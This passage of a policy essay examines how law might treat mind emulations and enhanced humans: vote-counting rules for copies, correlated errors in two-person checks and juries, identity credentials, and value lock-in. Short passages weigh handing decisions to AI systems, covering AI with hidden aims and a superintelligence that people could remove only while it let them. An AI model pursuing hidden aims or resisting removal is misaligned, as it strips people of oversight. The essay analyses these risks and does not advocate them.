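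Nobody could check the AI's answer, and this is the objection that matters most for a human-decision requirement. If the AI misjudged the volunteer or pursued a different goal, its report would look the same as an honest one. The people in charge would also choose the volunteer, the day of the recording and the instructions, and they could keep changing these until the AI predicted an answer they liked. A rule that accepted the prediction as a human decision would at least have to fix all of those choices before anyone asked the AI for a prediction.

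## Counting copies: votes, juries and two-person checks

Even if a legislature decided that emulations are human, and courts ran them on computers that nobody could tamper with, many requirements for human decisions would still fail because they depend on counting people. An election gives each adult one vote, a criminal jury usually has twelve members, and some safety checks need two people. Those numbers are meaningful because humans come into existence one at a time. An emulation could copy herself into a thousand new voters within hours, all with her memories and opinions. Each copy might be as human as she is, and the problem would be the same whether we called them one person or a thousand.

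Bostrom and Shulman therefore pose a choice between changing one person, one vote and regulating the mass production of minds that reliably support a cause. The reliability is important because parents of large families have always produced extra voters too, but slowly and without much control over how their children vote.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, answer the objection that limits on copies discriminate against emulations by asking what we would accept for biological humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit births. If people could duplicate themselves at will, societies would probably change their constitutions to stop whoever could afford the most duplicates from winning elections. Limits that would be fair to humans with these abilities may be fair to emulations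 too. This answers the charge of prejudice well, but it shows only that some limit is fair, and the possible limits treat copies very differently.

### Four ways to count votes

In an online discussion titled *Ideas wanted*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked for ideas about democracy among emulations. The replies include several rules for counting copies. To compare the main ones, imagine a town with 100 voters, one of whom is an emulation who makes 999 copies of herself in the week before an election.

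| Counting rule | Her lineage's votes | All votes | Her lineage's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per running copy | 1,000 | 1,099 | 91% |
| One vote per lineage | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Vote divided at each copying | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Vote after a waiting period | 1 at first, 1,000 later | 100 at first, 1,099 later | 1% at first, 91% later |

If every running copy gets a vote, someone could buy an election. Suppose it cost ten dollars to run a copy for a day. One voter in a town of 100 could run 1,000 copies of herself on election day for about $10,000 and win, because the other 99 voters would have only 9 per cent of the vote. She could merge the copies back into one the next morning. The rule might also harm copies. One participant in the discussion predicted that a state obliged to give every copy full rights would severely restrict copying, and would end up with either a huge class of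 unlicensed copies who couldn't vote or an illegal underworld that it brutally repressed.

Another participant in *Ideas wanted* saw no special problem with copies, arguing that elections exist to show which side would win a fight without anyone having to fight. But a copy who exists for one afternoon would not be there to fight. The theory also gives no reason to let a frail ninety-year-old vote, and most people think she should have a vote because she has to live under the result.

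A rule of one vote per lineage removes any reason to make copies for an election, but it is hard on copies who have lived apart for a long time. Suppose a woman of thirty makes one copy of herself. Forty years later, one of them is a retired nurse, the other breeds horses, and they have disagreed about politics since their fifties. They have been two people for longer than they were one, yet they share a vote, while identical twins get one each. Copies, unlike twins, could be made by the million to win an election, but that is a reason to limit the making of new voters, and only a weak reason to halve each woman's vote for life. Both women remember agreeing to be copied, which weakens their complaint a little.

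The lineage also has to decide how to cast its vote, and the rule that stops people from winning town votes by copying themselves doesn't stop them from doing it within the lineage. If three copies decide by majority and split two to one, the outvoted copy can make two copies of herself and win three to two.

Dividing the vote at each copying prevents this, because the losing copy could only divide her own third. The total never changes, so the result changes only when somebody changes her mind. Shulman and Bostrom also mention this option. But if the woman in the town made her copies one at a time and gave each one half of her remaining vote, her first copy would get half a vote and her tenth less than a thousandth. It would be fairer to make her register the whole batch and divide the vote equally.

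Even equal division creates a hereditary class of people with almost no vote. A copy with a thousandth of a vote can pass on only fractions of that to her copies, while a biological neighbour's children each get a whole vote at eighteen. Dividing other entitlements would be worse. A participant in Armstrong's discussion suggested deterring illegal copying by transferring the creator's property and rights to the copy. Someone replied that after a hundred copies, a hundredth of a person's property and welfare payments might be too little for anyone to live on.

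A waiting period treats copies like children, who also start out under their parents' influence and can't vote for eighteen years. It stops anyone from gaining votes by copying herself just before an election and merging afterwards. But it only delays the takeover, and the delay depends on how the law measures time. If the law counts the time a copy experiences, a copy running a thousand times faster than a biological brain gets through eighteen years in under a week. If it counts calendar time, her host can pause her for eighteen years and wake her with the original's opinions intact. The law would have to require eighteen years of both. A copy who remembers forty years of adult life would still have to wait as long as a newborn to vote.

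Even this assumes that copies drift apart, and participants pointed out that someone could design them not to. A test could check whether a copy has diverged enough from the original, but participants thought it would be easy to cheat. They also saw that a government allowed to decide how copies must differ before they can vote is close to deciding how they vote.

One participant proposed replacing head counts with an artificial representative built from every voter's memories. The state would merge duplicate memories, so a thousand fresh copies would add hardly more than one. The nurse and the rancher would each add forty years of their own memories. This is fairer to them than any of the voting rules, but somebody would have to do the merging, and the representative would be a new mind that nobody had chosen.

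It would be more practical to combine the rules and regulate copying as well. The law could divide the vote at first, license only a small number of copies each year, and let each licensed copy's share grow to a full vote over eighteen years of both calendar and subjective time. The nurse and the rancher would then each have a vote, but the woman would not get 1,000 votes by making 999 copies of herself.

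### Two checkers who make the same mistake

A rule for counting votes should be fair because votes distribute power. The purpose of a second signature is to catch mistakes, so it matters only whether the two signers make different mistakes.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, reprinted by Langer and colleagues, applies to AI systems for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national lawmakers may waive the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in those areas can lead to detention.

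If the law came to treat emulations as natural persons, two copies of one trained officer could fully meet this requirement by working in separate virtual rooms and never exchanging a message. "Separately" requires each of them to do her own check, but the same photograph could still fool both.

Suppose each checker wrongly confirms a fraction p of false matches, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The chance that both confirm a given false match is

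p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that two independent checkers would both go wrong. The second is the covariance of their errors, which measures how much more often they go wrong together than independent checkers would. If p is 1 per cent, one checker working alone would let through 10,000 of a million false matches. Adding an independent checker cuts this to 100, adding one whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first checker's cuts it only to about 9,000, and adding an identical copy leaves it at 10,000.

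Two biological officers aren't fully independent either, because a blurred picture misleads both. A correlation of only 0.1 between their errors would let through about 1,090, nearly eleven times as many as if they were fully independent. A fair comparison would therefore be between copies and the pairs that agencies employ, who may have had the same training and use the same software, rather than between copies and an ideal pair.

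Copies would not always agree, since even one emulation may answer the same question differently from run to run. A second copy could therefore catch a slip, such as clicking the wrong button, but would be much less useful for catching mistakes caused by a weakness they share. If the original found it hard to tell bearded men apart, every copy would too.

A deliberate attack is worse than ordinary error. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them to find its psychological weaknesses, then exploit those weaknesses in every copy. A forger who had stolen one copy of the officer could show her different faces until one fooled her. Both checkers would then fail on that face every time, whatever their average error rate.

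The simplest fix is to require two natural persons from different lineages. That may not be enough, because two unrelated emulations might run on the same company's software and share its faults. An agency can test for shared faults by planting false matches and counting how many both checkers miss. Out of 10,000, each checker would miss about 100. Both members of an independent pair would miss the same one about once, and a pair with a correlation of 0.9 would do so about 90 times. Even the nurse and the rancher might pass, because they have lived such different lives. If an agency could show that they did, it would have little reason to refuse them as a pair.

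### Twelve jurors worth about one

A similar formula shows what happens to a larger group. If n people each give an estimate, and every pair of estimates has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. For twelve jurors with a correlation of 0.9, this is 12 divided by 10.9, or about 1.1. More jurors hardly help. The number can never exceed 1/ρ, so a thousand such jurors would still be worth only 1.11.

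An ordinary jury of twelve also counts as fewer than twelve independent jurors on this measure, because all the jurors hear the same witnesses. If the correlation between their opinions were 0.2, they would count as 3.75. The formula is only a rough guide, because it describes averages, and jurors argue with one another instead of averaging their opinions. Using copies as jurors would also weaken these arguments, because no juror would know anything the others didn't.

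Copied jurors would do particular damage where a verdict must be unanimous. Suppose each juror has a 10 per cent chance of seeing a flaw in the prosecution's case. Among twelve independent jurors, the chance that at least one sees it is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. Among twelve identical copies who hear the trial in the same way, it remains 10 per cent. Unanimity protects defendants largely because one juror may dissent when the others would convict, which wouldn't happen in a jury of such copies.

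For juries and other panels, a rule of one member per lineage works well. It would keep the three copies of a retired superintendent from deciding an expulsion case together. The rule wrongs copies much less here than in elections, because a copy left off one jury can sit on another, and few people mind missing jury service.

### Copies that act as one

So far we have treated each copy as a separate person who happens to agree with the others. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that groups of related emulations might act as a single agent, with members ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

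A group saves an emulation in a state where she works well and has the right loyalties, and tests copies of her exhaustively. It then starts a fresh copy for each task and deletes that copy soon afterwards, before experience can change her values. Members agree to this in advance. The group can thus have any number of workers with the same motives for as long as it likes. Shulman thinks such groups would also be more productive, since every worker would be at her best, and that in an unregulated market even a modest advantage could let them outbid emulations who wanted to go on living.

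The weakest point is whether people would accept deletion. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers believed, or leaned towards believing, that someone survives a journey in Parfit's machine. But he concedes that this concerns a copy that replaces the original, not copies that exist at the same time. Someone who expects to wake up on Mars might still object to being switched off at five o'clock because another copy will start work at nine. A copy who agreed to deletion in the morning might also change her mind by the afternoon. Shulman replies that the average person need not agree. Soldiers already die for their countries, and a group could copy the few people most willing to be deleted and train the copies to be even more willing.

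If he is right, a waiting period would be nearly useless, because these groups would be built to prevent the changes the wait is meant to allow. Punishment would also deter much less, since a copy who expects to be gone by evening has no reason to fear prison. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties might have to target the group's goals or whoever created its members. It would make sense for a drafter to treat such a group as one decider for every purpose, whatever the rule for copies who lead their own lives.

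Shulman also describes a good use for these groups, in which two states that distrust each other enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams. Each state would supply copies from a different lineage, and any inspector could raise the alarm without the others' consent. The copies' sameness helps here because each state knows exactly whom it has sent, and the check comes from having more than one lineage on the team.

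### If a thousand people supply everyone else

The counting rule matters more if most emulations come from very few people, as the economist Robin Hanson expects. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) predicts that most wages would go to the thousand most productive lineages, which he calls clans. Employers would have no reason to hire the second-best lawyer when they could run another copy of the best. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* summarises his forecast as a few hundred to a thousand originals, each with perhaps billions or even trillions of copies.

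If a thousand lineages of emulations, each with a billion copies, lived alongside about eight billion biological people, one vote per copy would give the emulations more than 99 per cent of the votes. One vote per lineage would give those trillion minds a thousand votes in total, or about one in eight million. Neither result looks much like democracy. A legislature that chose between these rules after the copies existed would be choosing who governed, which is a strong reason to choose the rule before any copies exist.

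Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly, and he expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate politics in firms and cities. Those coalitions could turn against one another, which makes this outcome less drastic than the one he took Shulman to be suggesting. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson describes Shulman's paper as a further argument for the belief that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

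His numbers depend on other kinds of AI being less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, and progress since 2016 makes that very unlikely. An employer with a capable AI system has little need for a billion copies of an accountant. But laws that reserve jobs for humans would bring back some of the demand, because emulations might then be the only software that could legally do the work. Employers would again want copies of the few people who did the work best or complained least.

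### Minds that run faster

An emulation on faster hardware thinks faster, so one running at ten times human speed would experience forty years during a president's four-year term. In Armstrong's discussion, somebody asked whether such an emulation should therefore have ten votes. The idea has some merit, since the emulation would have to put up with a bad president for ten times as long as its biological neighbours.

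The usual objection to weighting votes by speed is that speed costs money, so faster voters would be richer. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Votes weighted by speed would then be roughly proportional to spending on hardware, which makes the objection stronger.

Ignoring speed, however, would let someone gain votes by running many slow copies. A thousand copies that each run at a thousandth of human speed cost about as much as one at full speed, but under one vote per copy they would have a thousand votes, even if each barely had time to read the ballot. Weighting votes by speed would give them one vote in total. Hanson considers this feasible but warns that it needs intrusive monitoring. Dividing a person's vote when they are copied also solves the problem, without measuring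 how fast anyone thinks or giving the rich more votes, so it seems the better choice.

Differences in speed also cause problems outside elections. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson expects to be typical, an emulation would experience a thirty-day public consultation as 82 years and could write more objections than the agency could read. In a mixed jury, a ten-second wait for a colleague's answer would seem to last almost three hours to a juror running at that speed. Jurors and panel members should therefore run at the same speed while they deliberate.

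Terms of office are harder. A mayor running at ten times human speed would experience a four-year term as forty years, and by the end the voters might not recognise her opinions. If the law counted the four years as she experienced them, she would face election about every five months. It would be simpler to require her to govern at ordinary speed and let her run faster when on leave.

### Proving that someone is only one person

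None of these rules can work unless somebody knows how many copies exist and which lineage each belongs to. Companies already sell ways to prove online that a user is a single human being, but these methods rely on everyone having one body.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general idea of these credentials, which are digital certificates that let someone prove to a website that she is a real person without revealing who she is. "Person" here means a human being, and the paper takes no view on whether AI systems could be persons in some other sense. Each issuer, which might be a government or a company, gives a person at most one credential and makes her renew it periodically, so that she can't easily sell it. She has a different pseudonym at every website, and nobody can link them, even if the issuer and the websites compare records. A forum can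 therefore allow one account per person and keep out people it has banned, without learning anyone's name.

The scheme is meant to stop what security engineers call a Sybil attack, in which one attacker pretends to be many users. It depends on two things AI systems couldn't do in 2024: pass for a human in the physical world and break the best cryptography. Copying a mind is a more unusual kind of attack because the extra users are real.

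The best-known system of this kind in 2026 is World ID, which uses the pattern of the iris to establish that someone is both human and unique. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a paper on how to design such systems, calls this proof of personhood. In July the foundation behind World ID raised $52 million, and Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, lists Zoom, Tinder and the document-signing service Docusign among the companies connecting to it. By October its app was available in more than 150 countries, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), though users still had to visit a scanner called an Orb for full proof that they were human. The same month, Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reported new tools for banks,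 including ways to verify AI agents.

An emulation has no iris to scan for a credential that proves she is human. If she had enrolled before she was uploaded, she could keep using her old credential, but so could every copy who had the secret key. A website would treat them all as one user, so they would have to share one account, under a rule nobody had chosen. If one copy were banned for breaking the site's rules, all of them would be. When the credential came up for renewal, none of them would have the eyes needed to renew it, and a thousand copies could stop counting as human on the website on the same day.

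If the original were still alive, she could keep returning to the scanner to renew the credential for all her copies. The scan would prove only that a living woman had turned up, not which mind later used the key. Requiring emulations to appear in robot bodies wouldn't help, because twenty copies could take turns using one robot, or one copy could appear in twenty different robots.

A workable credential would have to start from the brain scan. The state could register each lineage at the time of the scan and issue every licensed copy a key, held in hardware that the copy could not duplicate. Adler and colleagues' pseudonyms could then help identify related copies. If all the keys in a lineage produced the same pseudonym at a given agency, the agency could tell when two copies from that lineage applied to check the same face match, without knowing their names.

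Unregistered copies would remain a problem, and finding them would mean looking inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society must be able to do this, partly to protect the minds inside. They suggest a digital inspector that would have full access, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. If the inspectors were emulations too, the law would have to ensure they didn't belong to the lineage they were inspecting.

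## Whether a wider definition frees decisions from present human limits

Registering lineages, dividing votes and inspecting private computers would be a lot of trouble. The best reason to go to that trouble is that enhanced people and emulations might decide better than anyone alive today. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. When a rule reserves a decision for humans, the decision can be only as good as the abilities of the people who may make it.
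2. Enhanced people and emulations could become much abler than anyone is now and still be human in the sense the rule requires.
3. A rule that admits them can therefore keep a decision human without freezing it at present human ability.

This middle-course argument is meant to avoid both frozen decisions and decisions by machine. It relies on the unstated assumptions that more capable people will exist before someone has to decide and that they will use their ability well.

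### Ordinary people with better advice

The first step leaves out the effect of advice. A minister with a good AI adviser can make decisions she could never have reached alone, so a drafter could keep the narrow definition and improve the advice. This needs no new kind of voter and could start now. The deciders would still be people who grow old and can't be copied. If a new dam were proposed, for example, the AI system would forecast its effects and these people would decide whether they wanted it.

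The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research group Forethought, that this arrangement would waste the adviser's wisdom. The essay compares it to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, since the beginner would nearly always be wrong when the two disagreed.

But a chess player has to move, whereas an official who blocks a project usually leaves things as they were. Suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 projects, of which 950 are good and 50 are bad. If an official vetoes 30 per cent of the good ones and 70 per cent of the bad ones, she blocks 285 good projects and 35 bad ones, or about eight good ones for each bad one. Her veto is worth having if a bad project does more than eight times as much harm as the loss of a good one. That may well be true of experiments that could start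 an epidemic, but probably not of house extensions.

The veto loses value as the AI improves. If only 5 of the 1,000 projects were bad, she would block about 85 good ones for each bad one. To remain useful, she would have to improve too, and the middle course offers a way to do that.

Bentham's Bulldog also expects people to ignore moral advice they dislike. If an AI system told voters that the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously, most would probably not change their behavior. The mistakes that survive in any society tend to be the ones its members least want to correct, so people would be least likely to take the advice they most needed. This is a real drawback of the narrow definition. But a rule meant to keep power away from AI and its owners also protects people's freedom to reject good advice.

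### Two decades for a child, months for a model

Even if more capable people would make better decisions than people who rely on advice, they may come too late. AI developers release new models every few months, while a child born from an embryo selected today will not be old enough to vote until 2045.

| Route | Possible gain | When such people could take office |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among embryos, as clinics do now | A few IQ points at most | 2045 or later |
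| Stronger genetic methods | 30 to 50 IQ points | The 2050s at the earliest |
| BCIs that improve reasoning | Unknown | Unknown |
| Emulation | Speed and copying, with other gains later | Median forecast 2125, with a one-in-ten chance by 2075 |

The date for stronger genetic methods comes from a discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a post about whether human intelligence amplification (HIA) would make AI more or less dangerous. One participant thought $200 million to $1 billion might produce the technology in five to ten years, after which the children would have to grow up. Another expected regulators to wait until a first, lightly modified generation had reached adulthood before allowing larger changes, and estimated about fifty years, though as little more than a wild guess.

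Genetic methods can't improve anyone who already holds office. They also change an electorate slowly. If every child born after a certain date were enhanced and adults lived to about eighty, it would take roughly fifty years for enhanced people to make up half of all adults. Brain-computer interfaces could work faster because adults can use them, but so far they mainly restore abilities that patients have lost. AI might speed up the research behind any of these methods, but it can do little to shorten childhood.

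Some supporters of enhancement accept that it can't keep pace with AI. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that enhanced researchers might solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. But it says this is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. The researchers would need years or decades, so governments would first have to shut down the companies developing the most advanced AI. A reader of *new cause area human intelligence amplification*, a March 2026 forum post, similarly objected that someone born now won't be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, which is too late if AI matches human abilities within 15.

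A decision can wait for more capable people if the present situation is tolerable, if delay doesn't settle the matter by default, and if nobody else can act first. A parole hearing can't wait until 2050, because the prisoner would serve the sentence in the meantime. Vaccine approval can't wait either. A permanent world constitution could wait, and so could plans to settle other stars. The decision whether to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could wait only if every company and government able to build it also waited, and a law about who counts as human would do nothing to make them wait.

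### Whether abler people judge better

The blogger TsviBT, who also wrote the post on the risks of amplification, made the case for amplification in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). Hardly anyone thinks the world would be safer if people were less intelligent. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so a higher level would probably be safer. TsviBT adds that wisdom and good judgement are difficult mental tasks. They matter most for problems that allow only one attempt, where people can't learn from failure.

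The later post questions that reasoning. Present intelligence might be the safest level because laws and customs have adapted to it. Tax inspectors, for example, can catch evaders who are about as clever as they are. TsviBT also imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. She would do little harm if she also gained an adult's self-control, but without it the result would be a disaster. Enhancement could be dangerous in the same way, because IQ is easier to measure than wisdom and therefore easier to raise.

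In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2026) lists human flaws that seem hard to fix even with enhancement or help from AI. People are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and they don't realise how bad they are. They compete for status while claiming to do good. Flattery and plausible arguments easily mislead them. Dai concludes that humans are not yet fit to build powerful AI, to oversee it or to serve as the model for its values.

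In support of this view, a participant in the discussion of TsviBT's post argued that intelligence seems to add little to strategic competence, because about eleven million people should have an IQ above 145, yet almost none work on preventing AI catastrophes. The figure is probably too high, since it assumes that the whole world has the average IQ of rich countries. The inference is also weak, because many of those people may never have looked into the danger, and others may have good reasons to disagree about it or to work on something else.

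Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, worry instead about what people want. They expect people to keep favouring themselves, their families and the near future unless moral enhancement reduces this tendency. They also argue that harming is much easier than helping. Anyone with a car could kill a dozen people in a crowd, but hardly anyone could save a dozen. As people become more powerful, those who pursue small benefits for their families can therefore do great damage to strangers without meaning to. Persson and Savulescu think people may also need cognitive enhancement to foresee the effects of their actions.

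An enhanced official who wanted a contract for her brother would be better than an ordinary official at getting it for him and at hiding it. Conflict-of-interest rules work tolerably well for ordinary officials, but they depend on auditors who can follow the official's reasoning. Moral enhancement might help, but someone would have to decide how much she should care about her brother, and whoever did so would have a great deal of influence over her decisions.

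Some of the flaws Dai describes can at least be measured. If an enhanced candidate made several hundred forecasts, examiners could check whether about nine in ten of those she called 90 per cent certain came true. The result would be better evidence of her judgement than her IQ, though examiners would learn little from it about her loyalties.

### An enhanced person or an AI of equal ability

Suppose a government must choose between an enhanced woman and an equally capable AI system for a job. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares favour the woman because humans come "pre-aligned". She has the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI system that talks like a person may have very different motives. They limit this claim to people one or two steps beyond Einstein, and assume that these people were visibly altruistic to begin with, became more intelligent slowly and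 worked in a well-designed institution. They concede that people could reasonably fear a power grab.

These limits are a problem for the second step of the middle-course argument. If a person changes only a little, we can be more confident that she is still like us, but she gains fewer abilities that we lack. A rule that admitted enhanced people only if their enhancements were modest would still tie decisions to a fixed level of ability, though a somewhat higher one.

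*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an online essay, makes the more ambitious argument that people linked to computers could become superintelligent and keep their values, because they can observe their own motives from the inside. Those who also understood how brains work could notice and correct any drift in their values. The essay acknowledges that people often behave badly when they have just gained power, and therefore proposes choosing candidates with long records of helping others, interviewing their close friends, and enhancing several people together so that no one of them could go astray alone.

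One of the essay's examples counts against relying on introspection. A patient with an electrode in her brain found that she could give herself erotic pleasure by pressing a button to stimulate it, and she did this so often that she neglected all her obligations. She could presumably tell what was happening to her, but she kept pressing the button. People can also be wrong about their own minds, as the Lausanne experiment with BCI users showed.

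In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether shared ancestry keeps people's values similar once they become extremely powerful. A common fear about AI is that a system whose values match ours in familiar cases will diverge from us disastrously when it pursues them to the limit. Carlsmith points out that this could also happen between humans. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two could run a hospital together without noticing the difference, but with unlimited power, one might fill the universe with bliss and the other might empty it of life. He argues that nobody has shown that similar bodies, genes and upbringings are enough to prevent such a split. He still thinks a great many humans would do far better than an AI system with arbitrary goals.

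Shared ancestry is therefore good evidence of how someone will behave in situations like those people have already faced. We have centuries of experience with very clever humans, and a woman slightly cleverer than any of them would probably behave like them. We can infer much less from that experience about someone who thinks a thousand times better and answers to nobody.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that developers can test an AI system in many simulated emergencies and may learn to read its thoughts directly. Nobody can check a biological official in these ways, but she has only one body, she sleeps, and a court can send her to prison. If she is only modestly enhanced, these limits and her resemblance to other people make her the safer choice, at least until someone can reliably verify an AI system's motives. An emulation of her would start with her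 values but without most of these limits.

### Deciders who never retire

An emulation need not grow old, so a rule meant to free decisions from present human limits could instead tie them to present-day opinions. Finnveden and colleagues, including Carl Shulman, who also wrote about groups of emulations, call this danger value lock-in. It occurs when powerful people and institutions that might have come to hold many different values hold only a few of them and are very unlikely ever to adopt others.

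Scriptures and constitutions already preserve values, but only roughly. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. A regime with an emulation of its founder could consult a fresh copy of her on each hard case, as Shulman's groups would use a fresh copy for each task. Every copy would start from the state saved on the day she took power. Officials could brief several copies in different ways and let them argue, to reduce the effect of a slanted briefing.

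Keeping the recording intact would be the easy part. If each of three stored copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of damage at a given point, a majority would be wrong there about three times in 10,000, or about once in 100,000 with five copies. Storing the copies on different continents would also protect the recording from a fire or an earthquake.

It is less clear how much mortality has protected people from tyrants. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. Most dictators lose power for other reasons, such as coups and invasions. An undying ruler would still need loyal soldiers and officials, and AI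 systems could fill those roles. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime with those systems and the backing of most of the world's economic and military power could keep its values for millions of years. They argue only that this is feasible and leave open how likely it is.

They also expect purpose-built AI to preserve values better than emulations would, because each copy of a person wants her own happiness and human values drift. Excluding emulations from office would therefore not prevent lock-in. But a regime that let AI systems make decisions reserved for humans would break its own law, while one that consulted its founder's saved mind forever would comply if emulations count as human.

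The same thing could happen on a smaller scale without a tyrant. A court of nine judges who each serve 27 years gets a new member every three years on average. If the judges could upload and keep their seats, the court might never get another new member. A continuity test could make this worse, because an emulated judge who feared losing her status by changing too much would have a reason not to change at all.

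Biological people could also make their own opinions permanent. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical religious believer who uses neuroscience or a brain-computer interface to make it much harder to lose their faith, and who never undoes the change. A legislator who did this would still be human by almost any test, but debating with them would be pointless.

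Some stability is desirable, since few people want each generation to reconsider whether to abolish slavery. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except through processes its members endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. An emulation who kept living, learning and facing elections could belong to such an institution, but the founder whom officials reset after each question could not, because nothing she heard would change her later answers.

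### Handing the decisions to AI

If ordinary people are too limited and preserved ones too rigid, non-humans could decide instead, as Bentham's Bulldog argues they should in the long run. Nearly every past society tolerated some horror, such as slavery or judicial torture, and ours probably does too. Developers can aim for compassion and honesty when they build an AI system, whereas human evolution had no aim. Such a system could also think better and faster than any person. It might take seriously the interests of digital minds, which could eventually vastly outnumber humans.

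The proposal requires strong evidence that the AI systems have no hidden aims. The systems must also be excellent at philosophy, have stable preferences and remain willing to revise their values for good reasons. They must first have done well at smaller tasks, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog would make an early handover reversible, through something like a constitutional convention, and suggests requiring systems from several companies to agree. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

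Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that this would disenfranchise people by arguing that voters already hand most decisions to representatives. But voters can dismiss their representatives, whereas they could dismiss a superintelligence only for as long as it let them. Another suggestion is to give digital minds political rights, but their numbers would then gradually give them control of nearly every decision, which is the same problem as the voter with 999 copies.

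Skill at philosophy is the hardest condition to verify. Bentham's Bulldog proposes asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better than the best of them. They could judge its work on questions they understood, but if it reached a startling conclusion by an argument they couldn't fault, they would have trouble telling a discovery from a persuasive mistake. Dai's list suggests that they would often be fooled.

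The best use for enhanced people may be to examine AI systems that ordinary philosophers and engineers can't assess, and to report on whether a handover would be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares, in their supplement, want enhanced researchers for much the same reason. The middle course would then be a way to decide whether to trust AI, and need not be a permanent alternative to it. But the examiners would have to exist before the handover, which again means the handover would have to wait.

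### Postponing what nobody can undo

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and then take its time deciding what to do with its future, a period he called the Long Reflection. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord said he meant it to come before superintelligence and would ideally give it thousands of years. It would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people knew that the risk was low or unavoidable. Ordinary technology and politics would continue. Ord is hopeful because moral ideas have improved greatly over three thousand years, although few people were free to work on them.

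Dai supports a delay but doubts that more thinking time would be enough, since people would also have to become better at thinking. He also disagrees with Ord's plan to make the world safe before the reflection begins. Dai thinks flawed people could still make irreversible mistakes during the reflection, or end it early out of overconfidence, so the world would be safe only once those flaws were largely corrected.

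*For A Deep Reflection*, by Bentham's Bulldog, proposes having AI do much of the thinking, which might achieve more in a few years than people could in a thousand. One reader objected that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless someone checks them against experience. If each of fifty steps were 98 per cent reliable, and the errors were independent, the whole chain would be sound 36 per cent of the time. AI can't speed up these checks as easily as the reasoning, because it may take forty years to see how children raised under a new set of values turn out.

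Supporters of a long reflection have said less about who would take part. If it lasted a thousand years, or about forty generations, no biological person would see more than a small part of it. Emulations could take part throughout, which would give the first people to upload a large advantage over everyone born later. They could also run faster and produce more arguments than biological people had time to read.

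Another participant in the discussion of Dai's proposal suggested that moral progress comes from many people with different blind spots correcting one another. If so, neither a thousand copies of one wise philosopher nor a few AI models that everyone consulted would add much. The reflection would need people of every kind, including unenhanced people and those not yet born. Emulations and AI systems could still join the debate without a vote, proposing arguments for as long as they liked. The power to end the delay could stay with people who would have to live with the result and would eventually be replaced.

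### When the argument succeeds

The middle-course argument works best for a decision like whether to build a particular superintelligence, and only if governments can hold every developer back for several decades. Ability matters a great deal in such a decision because the main danger is that nobody notices a fatal mistake. Enhanced people could help if they had first earned trust on smaller decisions, and if their lead was small enough that unenhanced colleagues, with AI advice from several sources, could check most of their reasoning. Emulations could also help if they kept learning and their seats eventually passed to other people.

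The argument that a wider definition of "human" frees decisions from present human limits fails for juries, because their authority doesn't come from being smarter than everyone else. It also fails for a parole hearing next week, because no one more capable than present humans will be available by then. If AI developers won't wait for more capable humans, the choice for at least the next twenty years is likely to be between AI systems and ordinary people advised by them, however widely the law defines a human.

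## How a wider definition can be abused, and rules that prevent it

The benefits of widening the definition of a human may be decades away, but a company could exploit a wider definition as soon as it became law. The company could pair a machine with a person who takes part in name only, or press for a series of small extensions to the definition. It could also persuade a legislature to rewrite one general definition, or leave an AI system to decide what "human" means.

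### A human in name only

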